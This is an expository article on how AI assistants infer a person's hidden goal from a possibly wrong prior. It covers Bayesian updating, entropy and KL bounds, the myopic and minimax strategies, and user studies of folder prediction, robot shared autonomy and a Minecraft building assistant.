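# Assisting people when the prior over their goals may be badly wrong

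## Helping someone whose goal is hidden

In artificial intelligence, an assistant is a program or robot that acts to make a person's task easier. It can usually observe what the person does but not what they want, so it has to guess. The common approach is to assign a probability to each possible goal and revise these probabilities as the person acts. The starting probabilities can be badly wrong, for example if they are based on other people or on habits the person has since dropped. How far an assistant should rely on them is a question for decision theory, but information theory and the theory of prediction are also relevant.

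### A program that guesses folders

When someone presses Save, a dialog box opens on some folder. If it is the wrong one, the person has to click through the folder tree to find the right one. *Fewer Clicks and Less Frustration* (Bao, Herlocker and Dietterich, 2006) describes FolderPredictor, a program that tries to reduce those clicks. It shows three guessed folders as shortcuts and opens the dialog box on the best of them. Each time the person opens or saves a file, the program shrinks all the existing folder weights for that task by 15%, then adds one to the weight of the folder used. It divides each weight by the total to get a probability for each folder. Two professors and two graduate students ran the program for between four months and a year, and it cut the average number of clicks by half compared with the Windows default.

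FolderPredictor picks the three folders that together give the fewest expected clicks, rather than simply offering the likeliest. Suppose a student uses sixteen subfolders of a course about equally. If the box opens on one of them, it will usually be the wrong one, and the student has to go up to the parent folder and back down. Opening on the parent folder is rarely exactly right but never far off. Bao and Dietterich later tried a version that always put the likeliest folder first (*FolderPredictor*). Average clicks went up, though most differences between versions in that test were not statistically significant. An assistant can therefore go wrong either in estimating the probabilities or in choosing what to offer.

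Newer assistants face the same problem with far longer lists of possible goals. *PIRA-Bench* (2026) studies assistants that watch a stream of screenshots and look for the most probable set of intentions, given the screen and a profile of the user. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft, where more than 10^400 structures are possible.

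### Goals, priors and evidence

A goal is what the person is trying to achieve on this occasion, such as reaching a certain folder or cooking a certain dish. The goal prior is the probability an assistant assigns to each possible goal before watching the person act.

For example, a student keeps two folders, Homework and Slides, inside a folder called Courses, and two more, Letters and Photos, inside one called Personal. Half of the student's files go to Homework, a quarter to Slides, and an eighth each to Letters and Photos. The assistant's goal prior is correct if it gives the four folders these same probabilities, and misspecified otherwise.

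Now the student clicks on Personal. To learn from the click, the assistant needs a likelihood for each goal, meaning the probability that a person with that goal would have done this. Suppose the student clicks the wrong branch one time in ten. The likelihood of clicking on Personal is then 0.1 for a student heading to Homework or Slides and 0.9 for one heading to Letters or Photos. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by its likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

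P(goal | action) = P(goal) × P(action | goal) / Z

Here Z is the sum of the products for all the goals. The products are 0.05 for Homework, 0.025 for Slides and 0.1125 each for Letters and Photos, so Z is 0.3. The new probabilities, the posterior, are therefore 1/6, 1/12, 3/8 and 3/8. Homework has gone from the most likely goal to the third most likely, behind Letters and Photos, but it is still possible.

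If the student never clicked wrongly, the same click would rule out Homework and Slides altogether. That would leave Letters and Photos as the consistent goal set, which is the set of goals that the person's actions have not yet ruled out.

### Measuring uncertainty and error in bits

Entropy measures how uncertain a goal prior is. For a goal with probability p, take log₂(1/p), which is 1 bit for a probability of a half, 2 bits for a quarter and 3 bits for an eighth. Entropy is the average of these numbers, weighted by the probabilities themselves. For the student it is

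½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits.

One can read this entropy as the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the folder. Someone who asks "Homework?", then "Slides?", then "Letters?", and stops as soon as the answer is clear, needs 1.75 questions on average. If the four folders were equally likely, the entropy would be 2 bits, the maximum for four goals. If the student always saved to Homework, it would be zero.

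Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how wrong a prior is. Suppose the assistant starts with a prior based on the habits of a photographer, who saves mostly to Photos. The photographer's probabilities then determine how many bits each goal gets, while the student's real habits still determine how often each goal comes up.

| Folder | Student's true frequency | Bits under the true frequencies | Photographer's prior | Bits under that prior |
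|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homework | 1/2 | 1 | 1/8 | 3 |
| Slides | 1/4 | 2 | 1/8 | 3 |
| Letters | 1/8 | 3 | 1/4 | 2 |
| Photos | 1/8 | 3 | 1/2 | 1 |

The last column averages 2.625 bits when weighted by the student's true frequencies, compared with 1.75 bits for the correct prior. The difference, 0.875 bits, is the KL divergence from the student's true frequencies to the photographer's prior. With p for the true frequencies and q for the assistant's prior, KL(p‖q) is the sum over goals of p × log₂(p/q). An assistant that spread its probability evenly over the four folders would do better than one using the photographer's prior, with a divergence of only 0.25 bits.

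The order of p and q matters. The divergence increases slightly if the assistant gives some probability to a folder the student never uses, but it is infinite if the assistant gives zero probability to a folder the student does use.

### The hidden-goal model

Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, put the problem into a general mathematical form, the hidden-goal Markov decision process. (A Markov decision process is a standard description of step-by-step choice in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action.) Laidlaw and colleagues count it among the origins of today's "assistance games", in which a person and a machine work towards a reward that only the person knows at the outset. It has four main ingredients:

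- a set of states, which both the person and the assistant can observe, such as the folder now open on the screen;
- a finite set of possible goals, one of which the person holds from the start of an episode to its end;
- the person's policy, which gives the probability of each action the person might take, for every state and goal;
- the goal distribution, which gives the true frequency of each goal.

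The rest of the model consists of a list of actions for each side, a rule for how actions change the state, a reward for each action and a distribution over starting states. Each episode begins with a randomly chosen state and goal. The assistant and the person then take turns for a fixed number of steps, and the rewards add up. The assistant may base each action on everything that has happened so far in the episode. Fern and Tadepalli let it maximize either expected reward or worst-case reward, so both sides of the later argument can use the same model.

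In the doorman example, a person walks across a grid to fetch something. Every square has a door on each side, and the assistant tries to open the right door before the person gets to it. If the assistant knew the goal, this would be ordinary planning. When the goal is hidden, finding the best strategy is in general PSPACE-complete, even if every action has a predictable effect. Nobody knows a fast method for problems this hard. But the cases behind this result are rather strange, because the person's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help.

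### Help the person can ignore

Fern and Tadepalli therefore also define a narrower version, the helper-action model. Each action the person can take has a matching offer of help, and the assistant makes one offer before each of the person's moves. There is a bonus of 1 only if the person then takes the matching action. Otherwise, the person carries on as if there had been no offer.

The model makes three simplifying assumptions. First, in each state some actions suit the goal, and the person chooses among them without needing the assistant, which makes the person's behaviour good evidence about the goal. Second, the person recognises useful help and always accepts it. Third, useless help does the person no harm.

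Autocomplete fits this description well. Fern and Tadepalli also mention "Microsoft's infamous Paperclip", but people who remember it may doubt that its unwanted offers were harmless. FolderPredictor fits only partly, because opening the dialog box on the wrong folder can add clicks.

Regret is how much less reward an assistant earns than a benchmark, here an omniscient assistant that knows the person's goal. In the helper-action model, at least one action always suits the goal, so the omniscient assistant can always offer help that the person will accept, and it earns a reward of m over an episode of m steps. A real assistant earns one point less for each misprediction, meaning an offer the person does not accept, so its regret equals its number of mispredictions. If an episode has six steps and the person accepts four offers, the reward is four and the regret is two.

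This makes regret countable, which lets Fern and Tadepalli show that a simple assistant's expected number of mispredictions is at most the entropy of the goal prior, if that prior is correct. It also means that even an assistant that gets all six offers wrong leaves the person no worse off than if they had worked alone.

People often measure the gap in other units, such as the share of a user's actions that an assistant saves. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) had twelve graduate students play a doorman game. An assistant that opened doors at random would have saved 25% of the players' actions. An omniscient assistant would have saved only 78%, because the player always opened the first door. The two versions of their assistant that they tested saved 51% and 55%. The better version was clearly worth having, although it fell 23 percentage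 points short of the omniscient assistant.

### Three ways for the guess to go wrong

An unwanted offer can have quite different causes, and "the prior was wrong" covers only some of them.

The simplest error is to have the right list of goals but the wrong probabilities. The photographer's prior includes all four folders, and only the odds are off. Within one episode, the assistant can see the student click on Courses and shift probability to Homework and Slides. Over many episodes, it can count where the files end up and correct its prior. Fern and colleagues estimate goal frequencies by this kind of counting, and warn that the estimates can converge slowly, so help is poor early on. With FolderPredictor, users needed an average of 1.6 clicks per prediction over the first ten predictions within a task, and 0.7 for predictions in the seventies.

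Even with a perfect prior, an assistant can infer the wrong goal if its model of how people act on their goals is wrong. Suppose the assistant assumes that the student never misclicks, but the student clicks on Personal by mistake on the way to Homework. In the assistant's model, that click has zero likelihood given Homework, so the posterior for Homework becomes zero. Bayes' rule updates by multiplying, so no later click can raise it above zero.

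A real assistant has to be given this model of the person's behavior or learn it. Fern and colleagues began by assuming that people are close to rational, with better actions more probable than worse ones, and then adjusted the model to each person. Some of their players took a fixed path whatever the assistant did. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes explicit that what a robot should conclude from one action depends on the person's entire policy, including what the person would have done with a different goal. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that an assistant that misreads how people communicate could perform poorly with real users.

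The assistant's list of possible goals may also lack the true one. If the student creates a folder called Thesis, which the assistant has never considered, Bayes' rule still produces a posterior that adds up to one. But it puts all the probability on the four wrong folders, and one of them may get a high probability. This is mathematically the same as giving the true goal a probability of zero.

The original FolderPredictor considered only folders the person had already used and the folders above them. Fern and colleagues included the rest by mixing its probabilities with an equal share for each of the 226 folders on the computer. In a simulation based on 810 real requests to open or save a file, this cut the average number of clicks from 1.37 to 1.32. The fix was possible because a computer can list all its folders, but nobody has such a list of what a person might want in a kitchen. Fern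 and colleagues assume the list of goals is known, and say it is unclear how to learn one from observation because goals, unlike actions, are not directly visible.

Current robotics still has this gap. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, treat building the list of goals, learning the person's policy and inferring the current goal as separate problems. They point out that methods for inferring the goal take the list and the policy as given, and they know of no earlier work in which a robot builds the list for itself.

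### What to do about a doubtful prior

There are broadly three ways to choose an assistant's strategy when the person's goal is hidden. The Bayesian approach is to estimate the prior as well as possible, update it as the person acts, and choose whatever has the highest expected reward. The minimax approach is to choose the strategy whose largest possible regret is smallest, which limits how bad the outcome can get but may do worse on average. The universal-prediction approach, which comes from data compression and online forecasting, treats each possible goal as a source of predictions about the person and looks for a single method that does almost as well as the best of them, whichever that is. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) applies this third approach to a person and an assistant who interact repeatedly. It puts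 no prior on the person's preferences, which may change from round to round in any pattern fixed in advance. It measures regret against the best fixed pair of policies, one for the person and one for the assistant, that could have been chosen in hindsight, so its regret figures can't be compared directly with counts of mispredictions.

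## The case for trusting the prior

An assistant that acts on a prior will sometimes favour the wrong goal. Bayesians reply that every assistant favours some goals over others, even without a prior, and that a prior at least makes that preference explicit, so people can check it against data.

The student's four folders illustrate this. Suppose the student never misclicks and the assistant makes one offer before each click, first Courses or Personal and then one of the two folders inside. The table gives the number of mispredictions for each folder under three ways of choosing offers.

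| Offers | Homework | Slides | Letters | Photos | Average for this student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courses, then Homework or Letters | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.625 |
| Personal, then Homework or Photos | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.125 |
| A coin toss each time (expected number) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The mispredictions in each row add up to four, and would in any other row too, because any first offer is wrong for two of the folders and any next offer is wrong for one folder in each pair. The assistant can only choose which folders get the mispredictions. The coin gives up a perfect record on the folder the student uses most to do better on one the student seldom uses, so it isn't neutral.

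The statistician Abraham Wald proved that, in a problem with finitely many goals, a strategy is optimal for some prior if no other strategy does at least as well on every goal and better on some. So someone who chooses such a strategy without mentioning a prior has still chosen as if they had one. Bayesians would rather write the prior down, because it is much easier to notice that "Photos, 50%" is wrong than that a rule for opening dialog boxes suits photographers.

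An assistant can also use probabilities to compare different kinds of help. Fern and Tadepalli list three: asking the person what they want, helping with the likeliest goal, and doing something useful for many goals at once. They point out that asking is often hard because people and computers don't share a language for goals. To choose between the other two, the assistant needs some idea of how likely each goal is.

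### The myopic policy

Fern and Tadepalli's simple assistant for the helper-action model follows what they call the myopic policy. It keeps track of the consistent goal set, the goals that the person's actions have not yet ruled out. For each offer it could make, it adds up the prior probabilities of the consistent goals for which the person would accept that offer, and it makes the offer with the largest total:

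offer = the action a that maximizes q(C ∩ G(a))

Here C is the consistent goal set, G(a) is the set of goals for which the person would find action a acceptable in the current state, and q is the total prior probability of a set of goals.

Tracking a set of possible goals is cruder than full Bayesian updating. A goal is either in the set or out of it, so evidence that makes a goal less likely without ruling it out has no effect. In return, the assistant needs to know only which actions suit which goals, not how often the person picks one suitable action over another.

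Suppose that in the doorman game food lies to the north, gold to the east and wood to the north-east, so that either direction suits someone fetching wood. The prior is 0.35 for food, 0.25 for gold and 0.4 for wood. The north door suits food or wood, with a total probability of 0.75, and the east door suits gold or wood, with a total of 0.65, so the assistant opens the north door. If the person goes east anyway, they can't want food, which lies to the north, or wood, because someone fetching wood would have used the open door. The assistant opened the wrong door, but it now knows that the person wants gold.

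That second inference relies on people always taking useful help. If one of the players who always kept to a fixed path had wanted wood and gone east, the assistant in this example would have ruled out the true goal.

### Why mispredictions run out

The doorman example shows why the myopic policy can't mispredict very often. Fern and Tadepalli prove that each misprediction at least halves the total prior probability of the goals still consistent with the person's actions.

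Suppose the assistant offers action a and the person does b instead. Write A for the consistent goals that a would have suited, and B for those that b suits. Any goal that survives must be in B, because the person did b, and outside A, because otherwise the person would have accepted the offer. The assistant chose a over b, so A has at least as much prior probability as B. There are two cases:

- If A holds less than half the probability of the consistent goal set, then so does B. The survivors all lie in B, so they hold less than half too.
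- If A holds half or more, then everything outside A holds half at most, and the survivors all lie outside A.

The consistent goal set starts with a total probability of 1. After one misprediction it holds at most ½, after two at most ¼, and after n at most 2⁻ⁿ. But the true goal g never leaves the set, so the total can't fall below g's own prior probability, q(g). This means that q(g) ≤ 2⁻ⁿ, or

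n ≤ log₂(1/q(g)).

This limit holds in every episode in which the person has goal g. With the correct prior for the student, the limit is one misprediction for Homework, two for Slides, and three each for Letters and Photos. If the myopic policy breaks the tie between Letters and Photos in favour of Letters, it makes no mispredictions for Homework, one each for Slides and Letters, and two for Photos.

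To get the expected regret, average the limit over the goals, weighting each by how often it comes up. If the prior is correct, that weight is q(g) itself, and the average is

Σ q(g) × log₂(1/q(g)),

which is the entropy of the goal prior. So the assistant's expected number of mispredictions per episode is at most the entropy in bits (a wrong prior adds its KL divergence from the true frequencies to the limit). If some accepted offers are worth more than others, the limit on lost reward is the entropy times the largest bonus.

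The limit on average mispredictions does not grow with the length of the episode. If the goal prior has an entropy of 3 bits, an assistant that makes hundreds of offers will still average no more than three mispredictions. The maximum entropy also grows slowly with the number of goals, from about 7.8 bits for 226 folders to about 20 bits for a million.

To show how much better a cleverer assistant could do, Fern and Tadepalli use a larger version of the student's folder tree, in which the path splits in two at every step and all the goals are equally likely. Every offer then has an even chance of being wrong, whatever the assistant's strategy, so the expected number of mispredictions is half the entropy. In a problem like this, the guarantee for the myopic policy is within a factor of two of the best any assistant could achieve. They left open whether the gap can be closed.

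### When planning ahead would help

For some people, the myopic policy of making the offer most likely to succeed is exactly optimal. Fern and colleagues prove this for a person whose choices are deterministic, meaning that in each state only one action suits each goal. Such a person does the same thing whatever the assistant offers, so the offer does not affect where they go next or what the assistant learns from watching them. The assistant therefore gains nothing by giving up an acceptance now for the sake of later ones. For the student who never misclicks, 0.625 mispredictions is the lowest average any assistant could reach without knowing the goal.

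Assistance is harder when the person has several good options, because an offer can then change which one they take. Two routes might suit the person equally well, but one leads through rooms where the next steps are much easier to predict. Nothing in the myopic policy favors the more predictable route.

An assistant that planned ahead perfectly would notice, but perfect planning is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. A problem in PSPACE is complete if every other problem in the class can be translated into it, so a fast method for solving that problem would give a fast method for solving them all. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

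Fern and Tadepalli's proof turns a logical game into an assistance problem. In the game, two sides take turns setting yes-or-no variables, and one side wins if every condition on a list is true. In the assistance version, each condition is a possible goal. The person secretly picks one and sets their variables at random, while the assistant sets the rest and earns a reward only if the chosen condition is true. The assistant can be sure of the reward exactly when its side has a winning strategy in the game. Deciding whether such a strategy exists is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

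Even in the helper-action model, exact planning remains PSPACE-complete if chance affects what happens after the person acts. So a Bayesian can define the ideal strategy but can't generally compute it efficiently. The approach is still practical because a rule that takes little compute comes with a guarantee.

### Doors, dishes and folders

The assistants that Fern and colleagues tested with people used a richer rule than the myopic policy. They estimated how much an action would help under each possible goal, then averaged these values using the posterior. The calculation assumes that all doubt about the goal will vanish after the next step, so it gives an action no extra value for the information it would bring. When several goals are still likely, doing nothing often scores highest.

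In the doorman game, this assistant saved players just over half of their actions. To see what planning further ahead would add, Fern and colleagues ran simulations with artificial players modelled on the real ones. The short-sighted assistant saved 54% of actions and took 0.03 seconds to choose each move. The version that planned furthest ahead saved 62% but took 2.6 seconds per move.

A second game was set in a kitchen with eight recipes and two shelves of ingredients. Twelve graduate students cooked while the assistant opened shelves, fetched ingredients, and mixed and heated them. This was a harder test because the player could not ignore a wrongly fetched ingredient. Fern and colleagues did not let the assistant pour, since pouring can't be undone. One version of the assistant tended to wait until a single recipe was much more probable than the others, and it saved 54% of the players'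 actions. The other acted sooner and saved 64%. In simulations of this game, looking further ahead made no significant difference.

The assistants in both games began with an uninformative prior over goals, so these results are good evidence for watching what people do and updating on it, but they provide little evidence about the value of knowing people's habits in advance.

We learn more about habits from the folder experiment, because its prior came from FolderPredictor's record of the folders people had used. The simulated user in the experiment took a shortcut whenever it shortened the path. Fern and colleagues added the rest of the computer's folders to the list of possible goals and had the program revise its three suggestions after every click.

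| Average clicks per request | Suggest once | Revise after each click |
|---|---|---|
| Folders already used, and those above them | 1.37 | 1.34 |
| All folders | 1.32 | 1.23 |

Revising the suggestions saved nearly three times as many clicks when the list of folders was complete as when it was incomplete. That makes sense, because new evidence can't lead the program to a folder that isn't on its list. The Windows default needed about 2.6 clicks, so most of the improvement came from the record of past use. The two changes took off roughly another tenth. The simulated user never overlooked a good shortcut, but a real user might.

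### Robots that help before they know

Many robotic assistants wait until one goal is clearly the most probable and then help with that goal alone. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) argues that this wastes much of the information in the robot's prediction. If a cup and a block both lie ahead of a robot arm, moving forward is useful whichever one the person wants.

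Their study is about shared autonomy, in which a person steers a robot with a joystick and the robot adds movements of its own. Hindsight optimization works like the averaging rule of Fern and colleagues. For each possible goal g, the robot estimates the total cost Q_g(a) of taking action a now and then acting as well as possible towards g. It weights these costs by the current probabilities and looks for the action with the lowest average:

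Q(a) = Σ P(g | joystick movements so far) × Q_g(a)

If the best directions for two equally likely goals are opposite, they cancel out and the robot adds nothing. If they partly agree, it moves in the direction they share. The name comes from the false assumption that the robot will learn the true goal at the next step. This makes the rest of the task look easier than it is, but keeps the calculation simple enough to repeat 50 times a second. The assumption would be a poor one if the robot had to go out of its way to learn the goal, but here it can learn from the joystick movements the person is making anyway.

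The robot updates its probabilities using only the person's joystick input. If it also counted the arm's movement, it could steer the arm towards the cup, observe the arm approaching, and raise its probability that the person wanted the cup.

Ten people with experience in robotics each picked up a canteen, a block and a cup, once with hindsight optimization and once with an older method that gave little help until the arm was near an object. Both methods predicted the goal in the same way. With hindsight optimization, people finished significantly faster and moved the joystick less, but they did not like it more. Their average rating was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (prefer the older method) to 7 (prefer hindsight optimization), which, with only ten people, was not significantly different from a neutral 4. They did feel significantly more in control with the older method, and one of them said of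 hindsight optimization, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own".

The results were better on a harder task. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, asked 23 people to line up a fork, held by a robot arm, with one of three bites of food. The joystick could control only two kinds of movement at a time, so people had to keep switching modes. The hardest part was turning the fork to point downwards, and it came at the start, before anyone's movements showed which bite they wanted. The older method helped only when its confidence in one goal was high enough, which took 29.4 seconds on average, and it gave no help for 69% of the time. Hindsight optimization could help with the turn before the goal was clear, because all three bites required the same one, and people using it finished the whole task in 18.5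 seconds on average. They also succeeded more often and preferred it to the older method.

But they did not rank it significantly above plain joystick control. When the camera had misjudged where a bite was, the robot kept pulling the fork back to the wrong place while the person tried to correct it. This could happen even when the robot had correctly identified which bite the person wanted.

Javdani and colleagues also tested a robot that ran entirely on its own. It was the fastest, but it chose the bite for participants, and one complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted".

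In a third experiment, 28 people tied ribbons around four boxes while a robot stamped the lids. The robot had to predict which box the person would go to next and work on a different one. One version chose a box as soon as its confidence reached 50% and then stuck to the plan. Another, based on hindsight optimization, kept revising its choice. The hindsight version never came within 8 centimetres of a person's hand, whereas the other version did so 0.4% of the time. The hindsight version was slower overall, at 66 seconds compared with 61. People's ratings did not differ significantly between the versions, though they were lower when there had been a collision.

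These experiments make a good case for using the probabilities of all the goals instead of assuming the most likely one. They are a weaker test of the prior itself, because with only three or four possible goals, a few joystick movements can outweigh most priors.

### A prior over houses

Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft assistant is at the other extreme. A goal in their game is a complete house, specified block by block in a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells with ten types of block, so there are more than 10^400 possible goals.

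With so many possible goals, an assistant seems to need an informative prior. If it considered every arrangement of blocks equally likely, seeing someone put up three walls would tell it nothing about the fourth. The entropy bound gives no reason for optimism either. The entropy of 10^400 equally likely goals is about 1,330 bits, while a simulated player building alone places or breaks only about 200 blocks in an episode. (The bound does not strictly apply here, because the player has to remove wrongly placed blocks.) The assistant can help only if it expects houses to have level floors, matching walls and roofs.

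Its prior came from houses that people had built in Minecraft for an earlier project, CraftAssist, which asked them to build any house they liked. Laidlaw and colleagues scaled down many of the larger houses to fit the grid and set some houses aside for testing. They trained a neural network on simulated building sessions to predict which type of block belongs in each cell, given everything the player and the assistant have done so far. The prior is in effect what the network predicts before the player has done anything.

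The network tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently, so Laidlaw and colleagues added a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier predictions. Without the penalty, the assistant built 18% of a house instead of 25%.

AssistanceZero separately predicts the goal and the player's next action, then uses both predictions to plan. Separating these tasks seems to matter a great deal. A standard reinforcement-learning method, which had to learn to predict the goal and act on that prediction at the same time, built at most 7% of the house even after careful tuning. AssistanceZero built 27% and cut the simulated player's actions from 200 to 158.

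Sixteen people then built houses with several assistants, without being told which was which. On average, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for a human expert and 1.7 for a program trained to imitate a human helper. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. They were particularly impressed by how it responded to corrections. If it had made the walls too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it would often remove the others.

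The houses in this study came from the part of the CraftAssist collection that Laidlaw and colleagues had set aside. The assistant had never seen them, but they were the kind of house it had learned to expect. The study therefore shows how much a good prior can help. It did not test what happens with a bad one, as it would have if someone had wanted to build a bridge or a ship.

### Is the prior arbitrary?

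Designers can estimate the prior from data about what people have done, which is one answer to critics of the Bayesian approach, who often call the choice of prior arbitrary. FolderPredictor counted the folders people used, and Laidlaw and colleagues learned from houses people had built. Fern and colleagues suggest starting from the habits of a whole population and then adapting to the individual. When they estimate goal frequencies by counting, they usually add a small amount to every count so that a goal the person hasn't had yet doesn't get a probability of zero.

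A person's actions can also correct a bad prior, often quickly. Suppose an assistant starts with the photographer's prior, which makes Photos four times as likely as Homework, and the student clicks on Courses. If the student takes the wrong branch one time in ten, someone heading for Homework is nine times as likely to click on Courses as someone heading for Photos. So after one click, Homework is more than twice as likely as Photos.

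Experience also corrects the prior from one episode to the next. One common method treats the prior as a number of imaginary past observations. Fern and colleagues do this for their model of how a person acts, and it works equally well for goals. Suppose the photographer's prior counts as eight imaginary saved files, with one in Homework, one in Slides, two in Letters and four in Photos. The student then saves 80 files in the usual proportions, including 40 in Homework and 10 in Photos. The assistant adds these to the imaginary files and gets 41 out of 88 for Homework and 14 out of 88 for Photos. Its probability for Homework rises from 12.5% to 47%, close to the true 50%, and its probability for Photos falls from 50% to 16%.

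## The case for guarding against every prior

Counting saved files eventually corrects the photographer's prior, but the student gets bad guesses until then. An assistant could instead choose a strategy that does tolerably well for every goal, so that no prior can make it fail badly. Decision theorists have two main ways of defining "tolerably well", which can lead to opposite choices.

### Maximin and minimax regret

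Suppose a program arranges a person's screen before it is clear whether they will write a report or prepare slides. It can choose between two layouts, which save different amounts of time.

| Layout | Saved on a report | Saved on slides | Least saved | Regret for a report | Regret for slides | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

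Wald's rule, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst result is best. Layout B always saves at least two minutes and A may save none, so maximin picks B. Savage's rule, minimax regret, compares each result with the best that any available option could have achieved for the same task. Choosing A costs four minutes if the person prepares slides, and choosing B costs six if they write a report, so minimax regret picks A. If w(c, s) is the benefit of option c when the goal is s, the rules are:

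maximin: choose c to maximize the minimum over s of w(c, s)

minimax regret: choose c to minimize the maximum over s of [best w(d, s) over all options d] − w(c, s)

Wald thought his maximin rule reasonable for someone who has no prior or does not know it. Savage called it "ultrapessimistic", and Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, sides with Savage. Manski's main example is a choice between two medical treatments. Doctors know how often the old one works, and they have trial results for the new one. Any rule that sometimes switches to the new treatment will occasionally switch to a worse treatment because of a lucky trial. Maximin avoids this by never switching, even if the new treatment cured everyone in the trial. Minimax regret also takes into account the loss from missing a better treatment, and in common trial designs it comes close to choosing whichever treatment did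 better.

Minimax regret can ignore evidence too. Sadler (2015), in *Minimax and the value of information*, reports that Parmigiani raised this problem in 1992. Manski's lectures, *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, mention a case that Stoye found. Patients differ on a continuous characteristic such as age, and the doctor assumes nothing about how results at one age relate to results at another. No patient in the trial is exactly as old as the next patient, so the rule makes no use of the trial. An assistant following this rule would likewise make no use of other users' records if it did not assume that people resemble one another.

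In the helper-action model, maximizing worst-case reward and minimizing worst-case regret lead to the same strategy, because the omniscient assistant earns the same reward, m, for every goal.

### A limit that needs no prior

With a uniform prior, the myopic policy simply offers the help that suits the most remaining goals. By the halving argument of the previous section, each misprediction then at least halves the number of goals left, so with N goals the assistant never makes more than

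log₂ N

mispredictions in an episode. Fern and Tadepalli's proof makes no assumption about how often each goal comes up. With 226 folders, for example, the assistant makes at most seven mispredictions.

Compared with a uniform prior, an informative prior lowers the limit on mispredictions for common goals and raises it for rare ones. The correct prior for the student's folders gives limits between one and three, while the uniform prior gives two for every folder. With 226 folders, the uniform prior gives a limit of seven, but a prior that assigns one folder a probability of 1 in 100,000 raises that folder's limit to sixteen.

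No assistant can do much better than log₂ N mispredictions in every problem. In the evenly splitting folder tree described earlier, every assistant averages ½ log₂ N mispredictions when the goals are equally likely. At least one goal must be as bad as the average, so every assistant has an expected ½ log₂ N mispredictions or more for some goal.

Tossing a coin before each offer achieves this. With 16 goals, the expected number of mispredictions is two whichever goal the student has, while any strategy without a coin makes four for at least one goal. Bayesians object that the coin gives up perfect predictions for the student's favourite folder, but someone who doesn't know which folder is the favourite may prefer to halve the worst case.

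### Tree rank

The log₂ N limit is often too pessimistic. Suppose that only one action suits each goal in each state, and that every action has a predictable effect. Each goal then has a single path, and all the paths together form a tree, with a fork wherever goals diverge and a goal at the end of each branch. For assistants that don't toss coins, Fern and Tadepalli prove that the minimax regret is exactly the rank of this tree, which one works out from the ends of the branches back to the start:

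- The end of a branch has rank 0.
- If two or more branches at a fork tie for the highest rank, the fork's rank is one higher than theirs.
- Otherwise, the fork has the same rank as its highest-ranked branch.

In a balanced tree of 16 goals, the 16 ends have rank 0. The eight forks just before them have rank 1, the four before those have rank 2, the next two have rank 3, and the starting point has rank 4. The starting point's rank equals log₂ 16, so the general limit is exact here.

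If the 16 goals instead lie along a corridor, the person either turns off to a goal or carries on at each fork. The last fork leads to two goals of rank 0, so its rank is 1. Every earlier fork leads to one goal of rank 0 and a branch of rank 1, so its rank is also 1. An assistant that always offers to carry on will be wrong at most once, when the person turns off.

To see why the rank is exactly the minimax regret, suppose this holds for every branch beyond some fork. If a single branch has the highest rank, r, the assistant should offer that branch. If the person takes it, the assistant mispredicts at most r times. If the person takes another branch, the assistant mispredicts once at the fork and at most r − 1 times afterwards, for a total of at most r. No other offer can guarantee fewer mispredictions, because the person may be heading into the branch of rank r. If two branches tie at r,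 the person may take the one the assistant did not offer, and the assistant may then mispredict r + 1 times in total. Repeating this argument at each earlier fork extends the result to the start.

The branch with more goals can have the lower rank. Suppose the path first splits into a corridor with five goals, of rank 1, and a balanced tree with four goals, of rank 2. The myopic policy with a uniform prior offers the corridor because it has more goals, and may then make three mispredictions if the person is heading into the tree. The minimax assistant offers the tree and makes at most two. If all nine goals are equally likely, the minimax assistant averages 1.44 mispredictions, compared with 1.33 for the myopic policy, which is a fairly small increase in exchange for a better worst case.

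A computer can find both the rank and the best offers in time proportional to the size of the tree. Fern and colleagues have no equivalent result for problems where some accepted offers are worth more than others.

### When people have several good options

When several actions suit the person equally well, the assistant can't draw the tree in advance, because the paths depend on its own offers. Fern and Tadepalli prove that finding the minimax strategy becomes NP-complete once people may have two or more acceptable actions, up to some fixed number, even if every action has a predictable effect. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but, as with PSPACE-complete problems, nobody knows a fast way to find one.

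The proof works like the one for PSPACE-completeness, except that the assistant sets all the variables itself. The logical game becomes 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of values satisfies every condition on a list. Each condition is again a possible goal and has three parts, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The assistant proposes a value for one variable at a time, and the person accepts every proposal except possibly the last, which they refuse if their own condition is false. By then it is too late for the assistant to learn anything useful, so it can guarantee a perfect record only if one choice of values satisfies every condition. Finding the minimax strategy therefore means solving the 3-SAT problem.

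The log₂ N limit makes a proposed strategy easy to check because, for any one goal, the possible paths multiply only after a misprediction, and mispredictions are few. In the doorman game, where at most two actions suit a goal, a strategy for 16 goals needs no more than 16 × 16 = 256 endings. An assistant can also skip the search for the exact optimum, since the myopic policy with a uniform prior keeps its log₂ N limit no matter how many good options people have.

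### Letting an opponent choose the prior

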